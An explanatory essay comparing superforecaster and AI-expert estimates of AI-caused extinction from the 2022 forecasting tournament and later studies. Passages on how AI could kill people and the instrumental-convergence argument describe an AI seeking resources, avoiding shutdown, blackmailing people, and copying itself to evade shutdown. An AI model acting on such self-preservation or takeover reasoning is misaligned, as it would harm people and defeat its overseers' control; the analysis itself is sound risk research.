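# Superforecaster and expert estimates of AI extinction risk, and what each implies for AI safety priorities

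## What did the 2022 forecasting tournament find about AI and extinction?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with a record of accurate forecasting put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. This risk includes extinction through misuse of AI systems and through systems pursuing goals nobody meant to give them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make and use predictions, ran the tournament to collect such estimates systematically. All of these estimates rest on judgment, because human extinction has never happened, so there are no past frequencies to calculate from.

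Which of the two figures should a minister or donor who counts only people alive today use when deciding how much to spend on AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm? Would the lower figure still justify spending much?

The calculation is usually one of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of ten lives. Since 3% is about eight times 0.38%, the expected loss from AI is about eight times larger on the experts' figure than on the superforecasters', before accounting for the cost and effectiveness of safety work.

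How much that factor of eight matters depends on whose lives count. On the present-person view, a decision should be judged by its effects on people alive now. Extinction is then terrible because it would kill some eight billion people, and those deaths can be compared directly with deaths from malaria or heart disease. On the longtermist view, the people who could live in the far future also carry great weight, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing. If there could be enough of them, even a very small cut in the risk outweighs almost anything else, and it may hardly matter whether the probability is 0.38% or 3%. The probability matters far more on the present-person view, because the stakes are limited to people alive now. The date of extinction also matters more, because most people who are middle-aged today will be dead by 2100 with or without AI.

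### Who took part

A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead, such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting competition that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in the 2010s. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best methods for combining people's answers were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. Each year the project moved its top performers into elite teams, and they became the superforecasters. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the project, now helps to run the Forecasting Research Institute.

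The criteria for domain experts were looser. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described how they were recruited in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks who had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research staff then decided which of them were experts and in which fields. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, made up of people willing to give four months to the project rather than a random draw from any profession.

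Published accounts all give 169 participants but differ on how many were superforecasters. Rose Hadshar and Bridget Williams both wrote with the institute, but Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Only a minority of the 80 experts were AI specialists. About 30 of them answered the AI questions, and 29 estimated the risk of extinction.

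### Four stages, and prizes for persuading people

Karger and Tetlock applied for funding for the tournament in the summer of 2021. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity, and many people were citing his numbers because they had no others. Karger and Tetlock wanted estimates from a large group of people answering the same questions, and they spent about six months wording those questions.

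Everyone answered the core questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range ones. The work then went through four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from every field, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and members argued and revised again.
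4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own.

At every stage, participants had to give written reasons for their forecasts, and by the end they had written more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash, which explains the "persuasion" in the tournament's name. The organizers hoped that paying for good arguments as well as good forecasts would push two groups with different kinds of knowledge towards a shared answer.

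### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check in time

For short-range questions the organisers could pay for accuracy in the ordinary way. They held back part of their grant for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when the answers would be in. (Of the 172 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts in the tournament, 38 have resolved so far.)

The usual tool for this is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which honesty is the best policy. The Brier score is the standard example. Say a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects to lose

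*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The derivative of this expression with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Reporting anything other than one's real belief costs money on average.

The formula does not work for extinction. If the event happens, nobody will be left to pay or collect, so the first term drops out. The remaining term, (1 − *q*)*p*², is smallest when *p* is zero, so a forecaster who believes 3% and one who believes 0.38% would both do best to answer 0%. The wait is also a problem, even for milder outcomes, because a few dollars in 2100 will not motivate many people in 2022.

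To score forecasts whose outcomes were still unknown, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had set out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* a few months before the tournament began. In its pure form, researchers randomly split highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and pay each team for predicting the median of the other team's answers. That median, available within days, replaces the unknown outcome in the scoring formula. The idea is that if forecasters expect the other team to study the question hard and answer honestly, their best guess at that team's answer is also their best guess at the truth.

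That "if" matters a lot because the payment goes to whoever correctly predicts the other group's answer, so when that group has a shared bias, the profitable answer includes the bias. Karger gives the example of a forecaster who has to predict what a random stranger in New York thinks about a complicated topic. The safe answer might just be 50%, regardless of the topic. Two teams could also collude, or settle on a round number without much thought. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that the rules have to make such strategies unattractive, and they describe measures of this sort as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes.

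Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring works where outcomes can be checked. Karger and co-workers split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them the same short-range questions. One group had no incentive, another earned money for accuracy against the real outcomes, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters' forecasts. Both paid groups did better than the unpaid one, by about the same amount. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review by other researchers, agrees. It reports that reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against real outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants spent as much time and consulted as many sources. It also notes that the experiment only approximated reciprocal scoring, since members of the public were predicting the forecasts of a separate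 elite and not each other's. Because all the questions resolved soon, the experiment does not show that the method improves forecasts about 2100, and no one will be able to show that for a long time.

In the tournament, participants gave three answers to each long-range question: their own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. Payment depended only on the two predictions. The figures of 0.38% and 3% come from the first answer, so they are unpaid opinions from people who had spent months arguing about the subject and had been paid for related tasks. Hadshar's summary describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised, which is true of the exercise as a whole but can easily mislead readers about these two figures.

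Hadshar reports that people with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' answers, tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This could be a reason to trust lower numbers, but I think it is a weak one because the top fifth of the experts is only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small circle who have been talking to each other about forecasting for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

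### The figures for AI

The tournament defined "extinction" as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000, and "catastrophe" as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is over 800 million people at today's population. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), doubts that anything in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death took decades to kill perhaps a fifth of humanity each. An AI disaster that killed nine people in ten would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. Neither definition covers a future in which everyone lives but humans have permanently lost control of events.

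The institute reports the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. With 29 AI experts, that is the fifteenth answer. The reason for using the median is that extreme answers have little effect on it. An expert who answers 60% raises it no more than one who answers 4%.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
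| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% (the "lower estimate" below), and the experts' was 3% (the "higher estimate"). Both groups rated AI the most likely single cause of extinction among those the organisers asked about.

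The size of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts depends on the date, which the 2100 figures alone don't show. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median is one in a million and the experts' is one in 5,000, a ratio of 200. The ratio falls to about 37 by 2050 and about 8 by 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 0.02 to just over 1 and then to 2.6. Karger recommends using the ratio when the probability will be multiplied by a loss, as in an expected-value calculation, and the percentage-point gap when the aim is to keep a risk under a fixed ceiling. Measured by the ratio, the two groups disagree much more about the next few decades than about the century.

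The timing of the risk also matters for the present-person view, because after 2050 a large share of the people alive in 2022 will already have died of other causes. Subtracting the medians gives a rough split, since the middle forecaster may not be the same person at each date. By that measure, superforecasters put less than a tenth of their risk before 2050, while the AI experts put a little over a third of theirs there. The factor of eight therefore probably understates how much the two groups' estimates differ in the risk to people alive now.

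The catastrophe rows deserve more attention than they usually get from decision-makers who focus on people alive today. A longtermist may see an enormous difference between losing most of humanity and losing all of it, because survivors can rebuild. But for someone counting living people, an event that kills a billion of them is already a large fraction of the worst case. Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times as likely as extinction from AI.

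The AI medians are easy to confuse with the tournament's figures for extinction by 2100 from any cause, which were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among domain experts of all fields. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2023 summary, opens with the any-cause figures, and they have been widely repeated. Karger himself mistakenly gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI at one point in his interview with Rodriguez, after giving 3% and 0.38% earlier.

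### Four months of argument

In the private forecasts of the first stage, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, these medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%.

The gap between the superforecasters and the experts roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio between their estimates fell only from 12 to 8, which Karger describes as about tenfold both before and after. The superforecasters moved away from the experts by lowering their estimate, and the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs by more. Karger is wary of attributing even this narrowing to persuasion. The change passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they were not after months of discussion, and the experts may have been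 responding to news about growing interest in AI safety.

Dropout makes the comparison even harder to interpret. According to the full report, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts left before the end. Karger thinks this is a serious problem for measuring how much participants changed their minds, but a smaller one for the final medians, because the people who left seemed unlikely to have changed their answers much.

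*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite the prizes. The format may have contributed. Participants typed comments to near-strangers on a website, and Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, complained afterwards that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

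Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after GPT-4 had also come out, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their answers. Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament* that they mostly did not.

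## Why did superforecasters and experts disagree, and how firm are their numbers?

Months of debate and the arrival of GPT-4 changed almost nobody's mind, possibly because the two sides had never properly understood each other's arguments. Alexander suspected this in *The Extinction Tournament*. He thought many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before and were trying to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, more time and a single disagreement to work on.

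### Eight more weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring them closer. The 22 participants formed two groups. The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested the first candidates.

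The question was slightly broader than the tournament's. It defined "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk and later questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's positions before looking for evidence that might settle their disagreement. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

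The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap.

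The organisers picked participants because they disagreed, so the study's 0.12% and 20% are not updates of the tournament's 0.38% and 3%. The worried researchers they picked will be more worried than AI experts in general. The study is much more useful for the reasons participants gave than for its estimates of the level of risk.

Simple misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. In a closing survey, participants wrote down the best three arguments for each side, and each group described the other's arguments much as the other group had itself. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, which seems right, since a few participants still complained that the other group had misread them, and people can list someone's arguments without understanding them well.

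### How powerful will AI become, and when?

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

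The sceptics gave several reasons to expect a four-century delay even after AI can outthink people at nearly everything. The last few per cent of tasks might be the ones that matter, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. Physical work has tended to be harder for machines than mental work, and an AI would need some physical means of controlling resources. Societies are also slow to adopt new tools, and may decide against this one. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

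The concerned participants thought the last stretch of AI development would be short, because AI systems that can do research would help build better ones faster. They also thought an AI could do its damage without robots, by paying or blackmailing people to act for it or by working entirely through computers.

### Could it kill everyone, and would it?

Much of the tournament's argument about extinction concerned people in remote places. In the teams' written reasons, which Hadshar collects, one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number perhaps 10,000, twice the 5,000 survivors that would rule out "extinction". An AI seeking raw materials, or trying to avoid being switched off, would gain very little by hunting these people down.

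Other participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has invented yet as ways an AI could kill people. They also pointed out that an AI could kill even people in remote places like the Sahara without hunting them down, by using up the resources humans need to survive or changing the climate to suit its machines.

On the present-person view, it barely matters whether a small group survives. Rosenberg and colleagues asked a question that is more useful here, which is how likely AI is to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1%, about eight times the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant said 32%. The concerned group's median was therefore 32 times the sceptics', compared with roughly 170 times for existential catastrophe. That is still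 an enormous disagreement, and it cannot be about whether a few people would survive.

The bigger dispute is about motive. Sceptics argued that few of the vast range of goals an AI could have would require killing people. One noted that people dislike having cockroaches at home, but nobody has tried to hunt down every last one. Sceptics also argued that violence is risky and uses up resources, and that systems that learn from human writing may pick up human values.

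The concerned group relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will do it better if it has more resources and nobody turns it off. Humans could turn it off, and they use resources it could use itself. The sceptics agreed that this could happen but did not accept that a theoretical argument shows it to be likely.

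The forecasts support the view that much of the disagreement is about AI's motives. The median probability that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics, a ratio of 600. For extinction through deliberate human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17.

### The same dangers in different centuries

The two groups gave similar estimates when the study asked about a longer period and a broader list of harms. These included extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI lowering average life satisfaction below four out of ten.

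| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows do not add up exactly because each is a separate median.)

If the dispute is mostly about dates, that would be reassuring on the longtermist view, since a disaster in 2300 is about as bad as one in 2080. But on the present-person view, the date is nearly all that matters. Most of the risk the sceptics predict falls after everyone now alive has died, so the agreement over a thousand years doesn't help us choose between the lower and the higher estimate.

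The first row is more relevant. The sceptics put existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%, but they gave a 7.6% chance of something terrible happening because of AI this century. Part of that 7.6% is for misery rather than death. The sceptics' median for a collapse in well-being through human misuse of AI was 4%, double the concerned group's.

Many sceptics found their own numbers alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one as saying "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

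### Which side has to prove its case?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the arguments about AI reflected a deeper disagreement about how to forecast anything unprecedented. One concerned participant said that sceptics assume survival by default and ask what would have to go wrong, while the concerned assume disaster and ask what would have to go right.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong in turn, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying gives 0.24%. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90% chance. Multiplying gives 59%, which leaves 41% for disaster. None of the individual steps looks extreme, and yet the answers differ by a factor of 170. (These are invented numbers, though the ratio happens to match the one between the two groups.)

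Each side had reasons for its starting assumption, and no fact about AI systems settles which assumption is right. Sceptics pointed to the many confident theories about technology that proved wrong, and to how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer.

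### What would change their minds?

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might shift people's views of the risk by 2100. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if the event happened.

These answers have to fit together. If *c* is the chance of the event, *q*₁ the risk someone would believe in after it and *q*₀ the risk they would believe in without it, then their present estimate *p* must satisfy

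*p* = *c* *q*₁ + (1 − *c*) *q*₀.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% after some event can therefore give that event at most a 10% chance, because a higher chance would mean the current estimate is too low. So it was partly inevitable that the sceptics expected their estimates to change very little.

The question most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to about 23% if it did not. For a typical pair, the gap of 22.7 percentage points would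 shrink by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5%. Most of that reduction comes from the case where no group reaches this conclusion and the concerned participant's estimate falls slightly.

Several much-discussed developments made no difference to the typical member of either group, including American economic growth averaging 4% a year to 2030, compulsory testing of AI systems before release, and AI-written apps reaching the top of the charts. But if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would worry more, because it would show that AI had become very powerful, and eight would worry less, because it would show that humans could control powerful AI.

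Each group's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether the tournament superforecasters' median estimate would reach 5% by 2030. Concerned participants wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, people who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, would halve their estimates. Of the nine sceptics who considered the researchers' views, seven said a change in those views would not affect their own at all. Presumably participants meant that if people they trust changed their minds, there would be a good reason. But their answers also show that neither group gave much weight to the other's judgment.

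By the participants' own estimates, news arriving by 2030 will not settle the disagreement. There are two reasons to doubt this. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might change people's views far more. The conditional forecasts were also unreliable. One question asked about the risk after two separate incidents in which AI kills large numbers of people, the second deadlier than the first. Concerned participants gave a median of 37% when they spent about ten minutes on it. When they spent about an hour on a fuller version, the median was 17%, lower than before the incidents, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

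### Suppose artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070

A survey after the tournament gives further evidence of how much of the disagreement is about timing. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something that transforms the world as deeply.

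| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Hadshar writes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate. The first row is lower than the familiar 0.38% and 3% because it covers only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who also answered the later survey. Their tournament answers had not changed. Leaving out about ten of the 88 superforecasters was enough to cut the group's median by 40%.

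Some of the apparent quadrupling may come from a wider question, a caution that summaries usually omit. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI. The later question, in the wording Hadshar gives, was only about the probability of human extinction once AGI exists, with no cause named. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes, with no assumption about AGI, was 1%, the same as their answer to the later question.

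Even taken at face value, the answers suggest that timing explains only a small part of the gap, and that the two groups disagree mostly about how dangerous AGI would be. The experts' figure is nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. The groups were also not very far apart on timing. In a companion post on AI timelines, Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and AI experts 20%.

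Anyone who now thinks the chance of AGI before 2070 is much higher than 13% should still be wary of citing 0.38% as the superforecasters' view. Their 1% estimate comes from a question closer to the situation that person expects, though the question's wording has problems.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

The higher estimate comes from 29 people. Even if they had been chosen at random from all AI experts, the 95% margin of error for their median would stretch from the ninth-lowest answer to the twenty-first. They were not chosen at random. According to the full tournament report, 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has made AI risk one of its main causes.

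People who already fear AI are more likely to join a tournament about extinction, which probably pushed the experts' median up, though nobody can say how far. Attendance at a meetup is weak evidence of bias in any one person, because someone who studies the arguments and finds them convincing might well end up at one. The superforecasters could also be biased, after years of being right by predicting that nothing dramatic would happen.

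Along with the background material, participants also saw a list of earlier estimates, which may have anchored the experts, drawing their answers toward the numbers they had just seen. Four of the list's seven entries for AI were 5%, and the experts' median in the first, private stage was 6%. The superforecasters read the same list but came out at 0.5%, so any anchoring effect on them was weak and would have raised their estimates. One participant, who estimated 22%, worried that the list had instead kept estimates low because people were embarrassed to exceed its highest figure, 10%.

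The most dramatic evidence that wording affects estimates comes from members of the public. One group gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. Another group answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was between one in 15 million and one in 30 million (accounts differ on the exact figure). Asking for percentages encourages people to pick a small whole number, but even 1% can be far too high for a rare event.

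Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates would not necessarily swing by a factor of a million, because they had months to think and had written out their reasons. But their forecasts about AGI show a milder version of the problem. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, would declare by 2050 that AGI exists. With the definition based on replacing human labour, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The groups who answered differed in size, but most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of AGI.

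Some forecasters may also have put in little effort. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a participant who said that team discussion faded as the tournament went on. Others complained afterwards that only about a third of their team took part in debate, and that some answers were absurd, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. A few careless answers have little effect on a median, but many quick, small guesses could lower it. The 2023 collaboration is somewhat reassuring, because sceptics who put in 80 hours each remained sceptical.

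Two findings seem at first to favour the lower estimate. First, as the previous section described, the people best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Second, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were. They interpreted this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when no result will prove them wrong.

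A more charitable reading is that people who expect AI to become dangerous only once it is very powerful will make ordinary forecasts about next year and frightening ones about 2100. Overestimating other people's fear is weak evidence that someone is wrong about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk, so track records do not settle the disagreement either.

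### Skilled forecasters are not one camp

Estimates varied widely within each group. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding those who answered exactly zero. At least one superforecaster in ten put the chance below one in five million. Most of the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near-certainty, with two far below the rest. The superforecaster median of 0.38% is therefore the middle of a very wide range, and few superforecasters would have given that number themselves.

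The 2023 collaboration had good forecasters on both sides. Several members of the concerned group had strong public records on short-range questions.

Outside the tournament, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9% in Hadshar's comparison. That is five times the superforecasters' median and below the experts'. Definitions vary between sources, so the comparison is rough.

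Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an excellent competition record, expected AGI much sooner. In January 2023, according to Hadshar, it gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. A few months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given 1% and 21% on the question about Bostrom. Samotsvety used a different test, whether a system could pass as human under questioning by a capable person with expert help, but that difference can hardly explain a 31-fold gap for 2030. The estimates for 2100 are close, at 81% for Samotsvety and 75% for the superforecasters.

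All of these groups are forecasting far beyond the year or two over which forecasters have mostly shown their skill. The tournament's horizon was 78 years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one 25-year study in which experts still beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than over short periods.

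## What have later results and newer forecasts shown?

No one will be able to score the forecasts for 2100 for a long time, but the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known by mid-2025. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, compares the answers with what participants had predicted three years earlier.

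### A draw on accuracy, and a miss on AI

Superforecasters scored almost the same overall as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from luck. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

Neither group beat either of two formulas that need no knowledge of the subject, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of all participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The choice of questions partly explains this, because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and on those it is hard to do better than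 predicting more of the same. But extinction would be a break from past trends, and a score earned mostly on questions where little changed is weak evidence of skill at predicting such a break.

The AI questions were not quiet. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
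| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it by more, though it is hard to say how much more. The four questions are closely related, because a forecaster who did not foresee how good language models would become at reasoning got all four wrong for the same reason. It is therefore fairer to count the results as one surprise, to which experts gave two or three times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were unrelated, multiplying the probabilities would give a ratio of about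 65, which would be strong evidence that experts understood AI better.

The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field. That tendency would make a forecaster look good in any field that happened to advance quickly, and it could also raise an estimate of extinction risk.

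The chance of extinction from AI is roughly the chance that AI becomes powerful enough in time, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. The resolved questions are evidence only about the first factor, because none of the 38 tests whether a powerful AI would try to kill people or be able to. They suggest that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, and that their 0.38% estimate is therefore somewhat too low given their other beliefs. But the same superforecasters gave only about 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, so correcting their views on speed would still leave them at about a third of the experts' 3%.

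Accuracy on these questions also doesn't favour either figure. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Overall accuracy is a crude measure here, since someone who foresaw the rise of language models but misjudged the price of hydrogen gets a middling score. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

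### AI kept outrunning the forecasts

The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, which partly excuses its forecasters' errors, but people making forecasts in 2025 had less excuse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

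Many of the predictions came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 to repeatedly survey experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Todd, a member of the panel, expected AI systems to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI systems reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, his forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also well above the average, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

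Todd's review is informal. He chose which forecasts to cover, and he describes his own panel answers as rushed. The review also includes one forecast that most forecasters got right, that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. That gives some support to the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who thought societies would take a long time to put powerful AI to use, but the revenue figures are evidence against them.

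The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median estimate was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. In September 2026, as Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

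AI is now far beyond what superforecasters thought likely in 2022. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI matching the best secondary-school mathematicians by mid-2025, and about a year later AI was answering questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* uses the superforecasters' forecasts as inputs to a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when there will be enough computing power to train an AI that transforms the world. With those inputs, the model gives a date of about 2090. Cotra's own median date was much earlier. In 2020 it was 2050, and two years later it was 2040.

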